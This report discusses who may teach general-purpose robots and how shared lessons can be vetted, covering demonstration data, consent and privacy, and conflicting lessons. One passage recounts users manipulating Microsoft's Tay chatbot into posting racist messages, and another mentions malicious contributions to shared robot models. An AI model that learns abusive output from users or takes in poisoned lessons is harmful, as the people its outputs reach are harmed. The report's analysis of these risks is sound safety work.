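# Who may teach a robot, and how shared robot skills can be vetted

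## How one robot's lesson reaches other robots

A general-purpose robot can do many different jobs in a home, hospital or factory with the same body. Engineers used to program each job by hand, but increasingly a person demonstrates the job and software learns from the recording. A lesson is anything a person gives a robot to change what it does later, whether it is a recorded performance of the task, a correction, or a written instruction that the robot stores. The teacher is whoever supplies the lesson, whether a householder or a company with paid operators. Most general-purpose robots connect to a network, so a lesson given to one can reach a whole fleet, meaning all the robots that run the same learned program or draw on the same store of skills. A fleet may number in the thousands.

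A reviewer, who may be a person or an organization, then has to decide whether the lesson is fit to share with other robots. A third-party reviewer is neither the teacher nor the robot's maker. The form in which the lesson is shared determines what the reviewer can check and whether anyone can withdraw the lesson later.

### Learning by imitation

The usual raw material is a demonstration, also called an episode, which is a recording of one task with camera images, the movements made, and usually an instruction in words. Teachers often produce it by teleoperation, moving the robot from a distance with a headset or a second arm while it records. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that these recordings are scarce because there is no public stock of robot data comparable to the internet text that language models could learn from. Teleoperated recordings suit the robot because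 the movements come from its own body, but each one occupies a robot and a person. The operator often cannot feel what the gripper touches, and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings prove useful.

Suppose an owner wants her robot to put clean kitchen knives in a drawer, and gives it 50 recorded demonstrations. If each lasts 20 seconds and the robot saves data ten times a second, she ends up with 10,000 records. Each record pairs what the robot sensed with how she moved it.

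From these pairs a computer trains a policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into movements. In the plainest method, behavioural cloning, the computer has the policy predict the teacher's next movement, compares the prediction with the movement she really made, and adjusts the policy to shrink the difference. As a formula:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_{i,t})-a_{i,t}\right\rVert^{2}$$

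*N* is the number of demonstrations, here 50, and *T<sub>i</sub>* is the number of recorded moments in demonstration *i*, here 200. At moment *t* of that demonstration, *o<sub>i,t</sub>* is what the robot sensed and *a<sub>i,t</sub>* is the movement the teacher made, for instance a list of joint angles. The policy is π<sub>θ</sub>, and θ is its weights, the numbers (often millions or billions of them) that determine how it behaves. The double bars denote the distance between two movements. "Arg min" means the weights that make the total smallest, so training chooses the policy that minimises the squared difference between its movements and the teacher's, summed over all recorded moments.

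The formula rewards resemblance to the teacher and has no terms for knives, drawers or fingers. If she habitually swings the blade past her own hip, a robot that imitates her well will copy the swing.

Minimising squared differences also pushes a policy towards averages. If the owner reaches for the knife from the left in half her recordings and from the right in the other half, the best single answer is a movement in between, which she never made. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, describes how recent systems usually avoid this by learning a probability distribution over movements, written *p(a|s)*, the probability of movement *a* in situation *s*. The policy can then learn both approaches and choose one. The squared-difference formula is the special case in which the distribution is a bell curve of fixed width.

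Drift is a harder problem. A small error puts the robot in a position that no recording covers, and the next error may be larger. *Robotic Assistant* (2025) points to a procedure called DAgger, in which the expert keeps supplying the right movement for the situations the learner gets into. An owner who records 50 demonstrations and then leaves does not provide these corrections.

Much current work adds language. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. Its training commonly starts from a model that has already learned from pictures and text, so it has some link between the word "knife" and how a knife looks before it is trained on any robot data. *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes the progression from RT-2, an early VLA that output movements as if they were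 pieces of text, to later systems such as OpenVLA and π0, which showed the benefit of training on large and varied collections first. One VLA can handle the knives, the towels and the dishwasher. The measure of difference varies between systems, but the policy still learns by imitation, and the sum now runs over demonstrations from a great many teachers.

### Three routes from one robot to many

The owner's lesson can be shared as a skill package, a separate file that a robot can install and remove. The file holds a motion, a trained policy or a set of instructions. In Live Science's *Your Robot Helper is On The Way*, Nick Hawes of the University of Birmingham imagined an app store where robots and their owners would buy ready-made knowledge, and robot skill stores now exist. Anyone who has the file can examine it, though how much they learn depends on the contents. They can read instructions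 or replay a recorded motion in a simulator. A trained policy is a long list of numbers, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing by reading it, so they have to run it and watch what it does. In principle, a skill can be removed without affecting the robot's other skills: the store withdraws the file and each robot deletes its copy. An offline robot keeps the skill until it next connects.

Skill packages can be hard to transfer between robots with different bodies. MIT Technology Review reported that when Stefanie Tellex's group worked on passing commands between two different robots, the positions one robot used to reach for a mug did not match the other's, so the group had to devise a translation scheme. A knife skill that one model of arm performs well may be off by several centimetres on another.

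In another route, the owner sends recordings to a company, which trains one policy, the shared model, on every owner's recordings and sends the new weights to the robots. Pooling is attractive because a lesson can help with jobs its teacher never thought of. For example, a careful grip learned on a knife handle may carry over to spatulas. Damage can carry over in the same way, including damage that a contributor intends. The company can inspect the recordings before training, but households receive only the weights and can judge them only by what the robot does.

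Removing the lesson differs from deleting a package because training sets every weight using the whole sum in the formula. The owner's 10,000 moments are terms in that sum, which may have hundreds of millions, so no weight holds her lesson alone. If the company deletes her recordings, it stops using them in future training, but the model already in people's kitchens behaves as before. The sure way to remove the lesson is to train again without it. The company could also go back to the weights from before she contributed, but it would lose everything other teachers have added since.

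Robots can also share the lesson as an entry in a store of written knowledge or instructions. The entry reduces the owner's 50 recordings to something like "kitchen knives go in the drawer, handles towards the front", in ordinary words or in a formal language that a program can interpret. A person can read the entry and object to it. If an editor deletes it, a robot that looks things up afresh each time will stop following it. But the entry leaves out most of what she taught. It gives the goal and the order of steps, while each robot relies on the skills it already has for the grip, speed and path of the blade.

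The same lesson can spread by more than one route. A company might offer the owner's lesson as a package and also add her recordings to the training data for the next version of its shared model. If a household then uninstalls the package, that does not remove whatever the model learned from the recordings.

### What the early systems shared, and who checked it

Robots first shared lessons as written knowledge. Researchers in RoboEarth, a project with European Union funding, built an online database from which robots could download task descriptions, object models and room maps. *A World Wide Web for Robots* (Waibel, Beetz and colleagues, 2011) reports three demonstrations. Two types of football-playing robot pooled what they learned about the shortest way through a maze. A robot in a mock hospital room downloaded what it needed to serve a patient a drink. A robot with a sensitive arm worked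 out how a cupboard door swings and uploaded the result, which a robot with cruder sensing then downloaded and used to open the door.

People could read the task descriptions, which the project called action recipes, but these were not programs. Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues explain in *The RoboEarth Language* that separate software on each robot has to interpret a recipe before the robot can act on it. RoboEarth ran one automatic check, which compared the parts and abilities a recipe called for with the robot's description of itself. For a robot whose description listed 158 components, finding the drink recipe and making this comparison took about 1.41 seconds. The check covered only compatibility. Its designers said it could not guarantee success, and it did not assess whether the recipe was wise.

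RoboEarth had no plan for reviewing what robots shared. Waibel and colleagues acknowledged legal, moral, privacy and safety risks but judged them "currently dwarfed by the technical challenges". Two years later, in *Representation and Exchange of Knowledge About Actions, Objects, and Environments*, Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues asked whether ratings based on robots' experiences could secure the quality and safety of the database, and whether it would need human moderators. They listed these among the problems that the version at the time did not yet address.

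*RoboBrain* (Saxena, Jain and colleagues, 2014) described a graph of 44,347 concepts and 98,465 relations between them, drawn from Wikipedia, other internet sources and the work of several robotics groups. *A Survey of Knowledge Representation in Service Robotics* (2018) contrasts this graph with RoboEarth's logical statements. The graph could hold images, facts of varying certainty and learned parameters, so not all of it could be read like a recipe. Saxena described the aim in *Wikipedia for Robots* (2016): "If one robot learns, then the knowledge is propagated to all the robots."

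RoboBrain gave each item a belief, the probability that it was correct, based on the trust assigned to its source and on feedback from people. Users could approve or disapprove a concept on a website, edit the graph directly, or physically correct a robot. Incoming data kept a pointer to its source. The designers also stored the original contributions separately so that they could rebuild the graph, much as one might retrain a model, after a failure or a malicious contribution. Deleting one entry would not necessarily undo its effects, because RoboBrain merged and split concepts as new material arrived.

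This is the most serious plan for review in the early work, but it corrects knowledge after it has been added. Saxena and colleagues describe no step at which a person must approve an entry before robots can retrieve it. Their experiments measured whether sharing helps, not how well the beliefs caught errors, and the results were mixed. When a robot could choose between two stored programs for turning spoken requests into steps, it scored 34.2 on one measure, against 31.7 and 23.7 for the programs alone. On the other measure it scored 24.2, below the better program's 27.0.

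The same year, Scheutz's *Teach One, Teach All* showed that one robot could quickly pass a newly taught skill to another. A person taught a robot named Cindy to pick up a medical kit by telling it to place its hand palm up above the kit, close the hand and lift. Cindy's software turned this single example into a script. The person then asked Cindy to tell a second robot, Aandy, how to do it, and Aandy could perform the action at once. The script is close to a skill package, and one spoken request was enough to share it.

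Scheutz also calculated that if 2 million robots each learned one thing a day, and only 1,000 of those things were distinct, every robot would gain 1,000 new items on the first day. His technical requirements for such a network include authentication, common data formats, search and the ability to replace software while a robot is running. Authentication establishes which robot is connecting, but the list includes no check on what a lesson contains.

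*How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) describes Google experiments in which robots learned through a shared model. In one, several robots sent records of their attempts at a task to a central server, which used them all to improve one neural network and sent copies back. In another, an instructor guided each robot by hand through opening a different door. The researchers encoded these demonstrations in a single policy, which the robots improved together by trial and error. They learned the skill within a couple of hours, and a robot using the final policy opened a door with a handle that none of them had encountered before. Levine and colleagues don't mention reviewing the demonstrations or having a way to remove one.

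It would be unfair to criticize the four projects heavily for these gaps. Their teachers were mostly researchers working with their own machines or with partners they knew, and RoboBrain's internet sources were established reference works. These reasons don't apply to a lesson from an unknown contributor in a private house.

### Fifty demonstrations and a drawer full of knives

The owner's robot now puts the knives away reliably, and she offers the lesson to the network so other households can use it. Her offer raises three questions.

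It is unclear whether she may teach this, because the recordings show the inside of her home and perhaps the people she lives with, and the lesson would change how other people's robots behave.

A lesson about where to put knives may not suit every household. Some keep them in a block or on a magnetic strip, and a family with a toddler may want them locked away. If the lesson is shared as a package, it affects only the households that install it, but if it is trained into a shared model, it influences the policy that all of their robots use.

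The skill may not be safe to copy if she was alone in the kitchen for all 50 recordings. As an example of what people want from a robot, Saxena and colleagues say it should move a knife strictly away from anyone nearby. Her demonstrations would give the formula no evidence about what to do when a child walks in. A reviewer could notice the missing rule by reading a written entry, but would have to test a trained policy by standing a dummy beside the robot and watching where the blade goes.

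## Who supplies the demonstrations, and who gives permission

The knife owner teaches her own robot at home and decides for herself to share the result. Few teachers in late 2026 are in that position. Most of the demonstration hours that companies report come from people paid to produce them, who may never own a robot or learn which company trained on their work.

### The teachers, one group at a time

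Company teleoperators come closest to being professional teachers. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day making a pair of robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He works for Encord, a San Francisco startup that charges robot developers up to $1,000 for an hour of data. Encord employs him and supplies the equipment, so it should be able to trace a recording to the person who made it. Flores is the first to check his work, and he deletes any attempt in which he spills.

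This excludes clumsy pours from the training data, but it may also discard recoveries from mistakes, which could show a policy what to do once it has drifted off course.

Flores knows that he is training robots, but it is less clear how much he knows about the buyers, since Encord would not name most of its clients to the newspaper. His recordings don't show anyone's private life, because Encord's operators work in a furnished replica of an American home.

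Teleoperators who work in real buildings can't offer that protection. Gatsby, a San Francisco cleaning service, cleaned a US home in 2026 with a robot that an operator in Mexico controlled, and its co-founder cites the extra training as a reason to be early. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss robot maker, says in a press release that a human operator starts every job for its factory robot and that it records every run, until the robot can do the task itself, typically within a month. The robot works next to the factory's own staff, who may well appear in the recordings. The company adds that the next robot can use whatever one robot learns.

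A much larger group of people film themselves doing chores. Micro1, a company in Palo Alto, has about 4,000 contractors in 71 countries who send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month, according to Yang's April 2026 CNN report, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. That is about 40 hours each, consistent with the company's minimum of 10 hours a week. The contractors wear a camera on their heads while they cook, clean, garden or look after pets. Yang says they need only a head strap, a smartphone and a list of chores. Micro1 provides filming instructions and labels the videos afterwards, but Yang mentions no test of whether contractors do the chores safely, so someone who handles a knife carelessly could meet every requirement.

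Ravi Rajalingam, who founded another supplier, Objectways, told Yang that only about half the footage he receives is usable. We can't use his figure to estimate how much of Micro1's footage is usable, because the two companies may reject footage for different reasons. Footage can also be clear enough to use and still show a bad habit.

These videos show a human hand, not a robot's movements, so developers have to estimate the hand's motion from the images and convert it into movements that a robot's body can make. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) quotes an Nvidia product director saying that it is much harder to work out exactly how a hand grips a tool than to recognise the activity, especially when the camera moves and objects are partly hidden. Companies use the video anyway because it is cheap. Yang puts hourly pay between $5 and $20, and nobody has to buy a robot. She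 also reports Nvidia's finding that more than 20,000 hours of first-person video improved success rates by more than 50% on tasks such as rolling T-shirts and using a syringe.

The supply is growing fast, if the suppliers' own figures are right. Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup, told Shao that its contributors recorded more than 1 million hours in the first month of a trial version of its platform, about six times what Micro1 reported for a month. Memories.ai says its customers include three of the top five AI laboratories, but that confidentiality agreements prevent it from naming them. Contributors may therefore have no way to find out whose robots they are teaching. Shao also warns that the recordings can capture co-workers and passers-by, who have not consented.

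In China, demonstration is partly a state programme. Yang reports that China has announced plans for at least 60 robot training centres, and the Miami Herald counts more than 40 state-owned ones in operation. The companies that run them choose the staff. In *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*, Hu (2026) found that robotics, data and recruitment companies were hiring stay-at-home mothers and factory workers, some for training facilities and some for ordinary workplaces. The work is slow. One trainer told Xinhua Silk Road, a Chinese business news service, that he produces usable data for only about three and a half hours of his eight-hour day and spends the rest correcting movements and repeating trials.

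In an interview reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, doubted whether hundreds of people working by hand could produce enough data quickly. China Daily (2026) reports that the operators of a planned site in Fujian province intend to run each robot 24 hours a day, with people in headsets guiding it through thousands of repetitions. The cameras at such sites should record little besides the robots and the staff.

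Other Chinese programmes record people outside the training halls. JD.com, an online retailer, plans with the city of Suqian to collect 10 million hours of recordings over two years, and Rest of World reports that the company eventually wants 100,000 of its employees and 500,000 other people to take part. Staff at an elderly care centre already wear head cameras that record their hands. Carers often touch residents as they work, so the residents become part of the demonstrations, but Rest of World does not report whether anyone asks the residents for permission. In Guangdong province, two suppliers work with dozens of factories to fit workers with head cameras and wrist sensors. One supplier tries to persuade reluctant factory owners by telling them that trained robots will one day work in their factories, a prospect that the workers wearing the cameras may not welcome.

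Hobbyists contribute on different terms. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and Capuano, 2025) describes a small vision-language-action model trained first on 481 community datasets, made up of recordings that people had made with low-cost robots and shared publicly. Nobody had to hire these contributors. They knew that strangers could download their recordings, though they could hardly have known about this particular model. People who walked through the room during a recording may not know that it was made or shared.

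Some people teach robots without knowing it. Microsoft Research describes turning ordinary internet videos, such as cooking tutorials and home repairs, into training data for VLAs by treating the person as a robot and the hand as its gripper. People who posted a video on sharpening knives meant to teach other people. They agreed, at most, to a website's terms, and no robot company interviewed them or checked their technique.

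### A stranger in the robot, by appointment

Both the owner of a home robot and the company's staff can help teach it. NEO is a humanoid robot that 1X, a Californian company, sells for $20,000 or $499 a month. It does basic chores by itself, but a person controlled it remotely for every task in a Wall Street Journal test, according to Fortune (2026). 1X presents this help as a feature. Its product page, *NEO*, invites owners to book an "Expert" for any chore the robot doesn't know, "helping NEO learn while getting the job done". Owners can also control the robot themselves with a phone app and a headset.

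SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on a Czech technology site, describes this Expert Mode most fully. The expert is a 1X employee who works in the United States. He can connect only after the owner schedules a session and lets him in by voice or by phone. While he is connected, the rings of light at the robot's ears change colour so that people in the room can tell. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets the owner mark rooms the robot may not enter. However, the expert could still see letters left on a table, and the robot can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* notes that the employee also hears through the robot, so blurring the picture doesn't keep conversations private.

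NEO's owners can refuse permission to use the data, but sharing is on by default. SMARTmania explains that each session improves the basic model that NEO runs on, so one household's session can change robots elsewhere. 1X says the robot works without data sharing, and TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes the company's assurance that owners "can always opt out" and that it does not sell the data. Opting out later does not undo earlier training. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

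All these controls belong to the owner. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) define "you" as the individual placing the order, who consents to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) by accepting the terms. The October 2025 version of the policy covers contact details, payments, browsing and job applications but does not mention what the robot's cameras record. 1X may well set further terms on delivery, but it does not ask the buyer's partner, child or visitors for consent during the ordering process. McGee specifically mentions children among those the robot would film.

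Consent from the right person may not be enough to keep images private. In 2020 iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had test models photograph the homes of people who had agreed to it. Workers in Venezuela labelled the images, and some of them shared pictures, including one of a woman on a toilet, in closed social media groups. According to SMARTmania, iRobot and the labelling company called the sharing a breach of contract.

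TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a home robot that learns from household data, and 870 replied. An answer calling the robot awful and a breach of privacy drew 340 votes, while 409 respondents were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. Only 48 were happy to let the robot train in their homes. Because the respondents chose to answer, the poll can't represent buyers in general, but it suggests that owners who willingly share everything may be a small and unusual group of teachers.

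Some people even pay to be recorded. Rest of World describes Daniel Wang of Beijing, who paid the equivalent of $22 for a three-hour visit from a humanoid robot and a human housekeeper. The housekeeper did most of the work. The robot took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing, because its main job was to collect data. Wang said he was comfortable showing his home and felt he had contributed something.

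1X expects to need its experts less over time. It claims that its newer software, the 1X World Model, can turn any request into action, even for tasks the robot has never seen. The software generates a short video of how the task should look, then converts the video into movements. SMARTmania reports that the software still struggles with pouring and needs twelve seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement. If the software improves, fewer strangers will need to see inside people's kitchens. But much of the model's ability comes from a huge amount of internet video, so more of the teaching would come from people whom nobody asked for permission.

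### Three powers that are easy to merge

"Permission to teach" covers at least three powers. The first is the power to command a robot now. If the owner says "put the knives away", the command no longer applies once the knives are in the drawer. The second is the power to change what the robot does later. If she records demonstrations, or tells it always to lay the handles towards the front, the robot will behave differently next week, even when she is out. The third is the power to publish that change, so that it affects robots in other people's homes.

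Teaching a robot can affect more people than commanding it, and publishing a lesson can affect more still, with less chance at each step to correct a mistake on the spot. Someone who gives a bad command is usually there to see the result. The effect of a bad lesson may appear on another day, when someone else is in the room, and if the lesson is published, the effect may appear in a thousand kitchens at about the same time.

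Current products tend to combine these powers. In a NEO session, the expert commands the robot, and if the owner has left data sharing on, the same movements help change the model that other robots will use. The owner explicitly agreed to let the expert operate her robot, but she may have forgotten the setting that allows the data to be shared. A clearer design would ask her two separate questions after the session: whether the robot should remember what happened, and whether 1X may use it for other people's robots.

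### From accepting an order to accepting a lesson

Matthias Scheutz, whose robot Cindy passed a new skill to another robot on request, also worked with Gordon Briggs at Tufts University on how a robot should refuse an instruction. They borrowed the idea of felicity conditions from linguistics. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* explains these as what a listener needs, beyond understanding the words, to carry out a request. Their robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, and can do it now given its other goals. It also checks whether its social role obliges it to obey this person and whether the act would break a norm.

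In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue that robots that understand language will inevitably receive commands that could harm people, so the robots must be able to refuse. The paper's conditions apply to commands and need some reworking before they can govern lessons.

The knowledge condition is an example. If a robot doesn't know how to do something, it has a good reason to refuse a command to do it, but that is also the usual reason for teaching it. A lesson depends instead on whether the teacher knows how. The owner has handled knives for years and can put them away without cutting herself, but she may never have thought about which movements are safe for a machine that can't feel the blade. A reviewer who has only the recordings can try to estimate a teacher's skill from them, though such estimates have limits.

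Capacity depends on whether the lesson is shared. Only this robot has to be able to grip the knife if the lesson stays at home, but if the owner publishes it, every robot that receives it needs a suitable hand and enough reach. Each robot can check its own parts, much as RoboEarth compared a recipe with a robot's description of itself, but that check can't establish whether a weaker hand will drop a heavy cleaver on the way to the drawer.

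Timing is the condition that differs most between a command and a lesson. A command can conflict with what the robot is doing at that moment, while a lesson can conflict with every earlier lesson on the same subject for as long as the robot keeps it. A lesson therefore needs a scope and possibly an end date. For example, a guest who cooks for a weekend may reasonably want the knives left on the counter. If the robot stores this as a general preference, it will keep leaving them there after the guest has gone. The robot should treat such requests as temporary commands unless someone with the right to teach makes them permanent.

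Social role is the condition closest to permission. When a robot is given a command, it has to decide whether the speaker may direct it in that setting. If it is being taught a lesson, the teacher's role should extend to the people who will live with the result. A parent has some authority over how a robot behaves around her own children, but being a good parent or a good customer doesn't give her authority over how it behaves in another family's kitchen. That authority has to come from the families that accept the lesson or from a reviewer acting for them.

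The norm condition is the hardest to carry over. In one example from this research, a robot is told to throw a ball. Throwing it to a child is fine, but throwing it through an open window is not, and a child might trick the robot by ducking in front of the window. A robot that receives a command can at least look for the window before it throws, but during a lesson no one can inspect every room where the robot will later use what it learned. Approving the lesson once is not enough, so the robot has to check again each time it acts.

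Briggs and Scheutz's approach is hard to apply to a robot that learns by imitation. It depends on explicit reasoning, in which a rule or a forbidden outcome is a statement that a program can look up. A policy trained by behavioural cloning contains no statement such as "do not carry a blade past a person". The robot would need a separate program to monitor the policy and stop it, and that program would have to recognise the danger from the same cameras. The five conditions remain good questions for a reviewer to ask, but a company can't simply install them in a trained policy.

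### When anyone may teach

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known case of a system that accepted teaching from anyone, whatever their social role. Microsoft designed it to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a weakness the company had overlooked. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, not from learning.

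Tay gave users all three powers. Any user could make it respond, a conversation could affect its later behaviour, and its posts went straight to the public. Microsoft could have allowed the conversations but had someone review what Tay learned from them before it took effect.

Tay is an imperfect comparison for robots. Its attackers wanted an audience, while a contractor who films herself doing laundry for $10 an hour has little reason to sabotage anything. A single case also doesn't show how often open teaching goes wrong. But problems would be harder to notice in robots. Tay's posts were public, so Microsoft learned of the problem within hours. If a bad knife lesson reached a fleet of robots, the first signs would be scattered across private kitchens, and each household might assume that its own robot was faulty.

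### Five people and a knife drawer

Suppose the owner lives with her eight-year-old child and her father, who has dementia. A care worker looks after him each morning, a guest is staying for the weekend, and the owner has booked a remote operator to help the robot with a sticky drawer. During the week, everyone except the father tries to teach the robot something about knives. The table shows one defensible way to divide the three powers among those five people.

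| Person | Command it now | Change what it does later | Publish the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes, on her own robot | May offer it; a reviewer decides |
| Child | Harmless jobs, no knives | May suggest; the owner confirms | No |
| Guest | Ordinary jobs during the visit | No | No |
| Care worker | Yes, within her duties | Yes, for the father's care, with the owner informed | No; may propose it through the owner |
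| Remote operator | Only the job the owner booked | Only if the owner agrees | No; the company may apply, with the owner's consent |

Everyone in the table, and anyone else in the room, may tell the robot to stop, because a needless stop does much less harm than a cut. A lasting prohibition needs the same authority as any other lesson, even if it would make the robot more cautious. For example, a guest who teaches the robot never to enter the father's room may think she is protecting his privacy, but it also means that nobody fetches help when he falls.

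Under the child's row, the robot won't hand a table knife even to an eight-year-old who is allowed to use one, because it can't judge her skill or watch her as a parent would. This may seem too strict, but a parent can always give the command. The row also lets her suggest lessons. That may seem too generous, though a suggestion has no effect until the owner confirms it. Children notice things such as the robot leaving a blade at their eye level, and banning suggestions would lose that information and gain little safety.

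Giving the care worker any power to teach is the most debatable choice in the table. She doesn't own the robot and may be gone in a month, but she probably knows more than the owner about what a man with dementia might do with a bread knife. If she teaches the robot to lock the knives away after breakfast, refusing the lesson because of her employment status would protect the owner's authority but leave the father less safe. Under the table's rules, she can therefore teach the robot within her job, and the robot tells the owner. The father should also have a say, as far as he is able, because the lesson limits what he can do in his own kitchen. If the owner wants the drawer left open, what the robot should do is a question about disagreement more than permission.

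The remote operator has the most skill with the robot but the least authority in the home. The owner invited him to free a drawer. If he also moves the knives to where he would keep them, he has gone beyond the job, even if his arrangement is better. The recording of his work is harder to classify, because it shows his performance in her kitchen, on a machine his employer built. Under the rules in the table, he can't publish it on his own authority, and his employer needs the owner's agreement before passing it to a reviewer. 1X's opt-out protects the owner less, because her silence counts as agreement.

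The owner's last cell may annoy her most, since she bought the robot and made the recordings, and many people publish recipes and repair videos without asking anyone. But a cook who follows a bad recipe can stop and think, while a robot that installs a bad lesson will carry it out, possibly in front of people who never heard of it. Appearing in a recording doesn't make someone a teacher, but the owner still needs the agreement of anyone who appears in hers, such as her father, because her right to teach doesn't include a right to distribute pictures of them.

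The robot can apply the table only if it can tell the five people apart, which probably means storing sensitive information such as faces or voices. According to TechRadar, Sony could not sell its Aibo robot dog, which recognises faces, in Illinois because of the state's biometric privacy law. A household could instead use a code on the owner's phone for lasting lessons and leave ordinary commands open to everyone. This would protect the two more dangerous powers without requiring the robot to recognise a weekend guest.

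### What makers' contracts say

Contracts already assign some of these powers, though not in such detail. One of the more explicit is the Chinese company UBTECH's *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP) for Walker Tienkung Products*, which covers a line of humanoid robots sold initially for research. The policy counts training a model on the user's own data as "secondary development", which therefore includes much of what this report calls teaching. Before starting, the user must file a plan with UBTECH. The plan should give the purpose and expected outcome, team members, tools, schedule, where the data comes from and how far the user will use it.

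If a user hasn't filed a development plan, UBTECH may restrict or stop the work, limit use of the robot, and require the user to restore it to its original state. The policy sets no standard for judging a plan and no deadline for a reply, and it doesn't say that the user must wait for approval. On paper, users only have to notify the company. UBTECH learns who is teaching its robots and from what data, which is more than most suppliers of household video could find out about their contractors. It is unclear whether anyone at the company reviews the plans for safety.

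Under UBTECH's policy, the company holds the data that the robot generates in use, apart from "proprietary data", and users may not share it with third parties without written authorisation. Proprietary data that users collect for their own research normally belongs to them, but the policy doesn't define "proprietary data". If the knife owner had a Walker Tienkung, her right to publish her 50 recordings could depend on whether they count as her research data or as a by-product of running the robot.

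For robots with several users, the policy requires the "deployer", meaning whoever installs and operates the machine, to set rules and supervise the other users, but it doesn't specify the rules. That may work well enough in a laboratory, but in a home the owner would have to devise her own version of the table.

The person who controls the settings is often the person whose consent counts. Boston Dynamics makes Spot, a four-legged robot that businesses use for inspection. According to the *Spot Privacy Notice*, service logs that customers send to the company may contain images from the robot's cameras unless someone has turned off image logging in the administrator's console. An administrator can make that choice for a whole site, but the workers Spot walks past have no such control, and neither do visitors to a house with a NEO.

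### How open should teaching be?

The best argument for letting many people teach is variety. Rajalingam told Yang that Indian kitchens and brooms are very different from American ones. Memories.ai's chief executive told Shao that two people making coffee in different kitchens can supply useful variation even though the task is the same. A robot trained only in Encord's replica home may learn to open that home's drawers but struggle with others. Research by Shukor and colleagues offers some support for using public contributions. Their small model, whose training began with community recordings, remained competitive at a much lower cost. This result shows that public contributions can be useful, but not that they are safe.

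Open teaching also affects who has power over the robots. When companies buy demonstrations, they decide whose habits the robots learn. About 90% of Objectways' customers are in the United States, and some pay extra for footage from American homes, even though wages in the United States can be three times those in India or Vietnam. This makes commercial sense because they expect Americans to buy robots first. But a household elsewhere may then get a robot trained to put knives where Americans keep them. Its members can change that if they can teach the robot themselves, but if only the maker can teach it, they have to hope that someone buys footage of kitchens like theirs.

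The benefit to robots' performance is less certain than the spending suggests. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World it is "very unproven" that teleoperation and first-person video will produce robots able to work in any environment. If he is right, companies may be recording many private homes without ever getting such robots.

Restricting who may teach makes it easier to hold someone to account. An employer can find out who made a harmful recording, review that person's other work and stop using it. If the recording was uploaded anonymously, there may be no one to ask. Restriction also makes training possible. Encord can show its staff how to hold a knife near a person, whereas a company that accepts public uploads has to work with whatever people send. For tasks that involve blades, medicines or lifting people, it seems reasonable to insist on known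 and trained teachers, even if the demonstrations are less varied.

Restriction has a weakness, which is that it usually leaves the maker in charge of everything. UBTECH receives the plans, holds most of the data and decides when to act against a user. 1X employs the experts, trains the model and wrote the terms that owners agree to. A maker may use these powers carefully, but it also profits when its robots learn quickly, and a household that objects to something the shared model has learned can do little except stop using the robot. The iRobot case also suggests some caution about relying on accountability, because the companies could identify which contracts the workers had broken, but this did not help the woman in the photograph.

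Much of this disagreement eases if commanding, teaching and publishing don't have to be equally open. Nearly everyone in a home can be allowed to give ordinary commands, and the people who live or work there can teach the robot within their roles. Publishing can be much more restricted, requiring a named teacher, consent from the people recorded and a review by someone else. Lessons stay varied because anyone can still offer one, and the reviewer has someone to question when a lesson looks wrong. The arrangement's success depends heavily on who the reviewer is. If the maker alone decides what to publish, a family can teach its own robot as it likes and still have no say in what the robot learns from the next update.

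## What to do when teachers want different things

Even careful, honest teachers who are entitled to teach a robot can give it conflicting lessons. Some disagreements are about method: two people may put the same knife in the same drawer but reach for it from opposite sides, and either way works as long as the robot picks one. Others are about taste, such as whether knives belong in a drawer or in a block on the counter. Neither person is mistaken, but a robot that follows the wrong one fails its household. The most serious disagreements are about what is acceptable, such as whether a robot may carry a knife while a child is in the kitchen. In these cases, the lesson may put someone other than the teacher at risk.

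Recordings don't come labeled with the reasons teachers differ. A wide detour around a high chair could reflect a safety rule, a habit, or a bag that happened to be on the floor that day. If a company pools the recordings without asking the teachers for their reasons, the training formula will resolve all these differences in the same way.

### A compromise that hits the vase

The knife owner who reached from both sides in her own recordings taught a simple policy to reach down the middle, and the same thing can happen between teachers. Suppose a company pools lessons on carrying a cup past a vase. Some teachers steer 0.3 m to the left of it and the rest 0.3 m to the right. If *p* is the share who go right and *x* is how far to the right of the vase's centre the robot passes, a policy trained on squared error chooses the *x* that minimises

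$$p\,(x-0.3)^2+(1-p)\,(x+0.3)^2$$

The answer is *x* = 0.3(2*p* − 1). When the teachers split evenly, *x* is zero and the robot goes straight into the vase. A 60/40 split moves it only 0.06 m to the side. If the vase is 20 cm wide and the robot's hand 10 cm, the hand clears the vase only when more than three-quarters of the teachers choose the same side. Every teacher missed the vase, so a reviewer who watched the recordings one by one would have no reason to reject any recording.

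If an engineer trains on plain distance instead of squared distance, the best single answer is the median, so a 60% majority gets its full 0.3 m. Choosing an error measure therefore also means choosing a voting rule.

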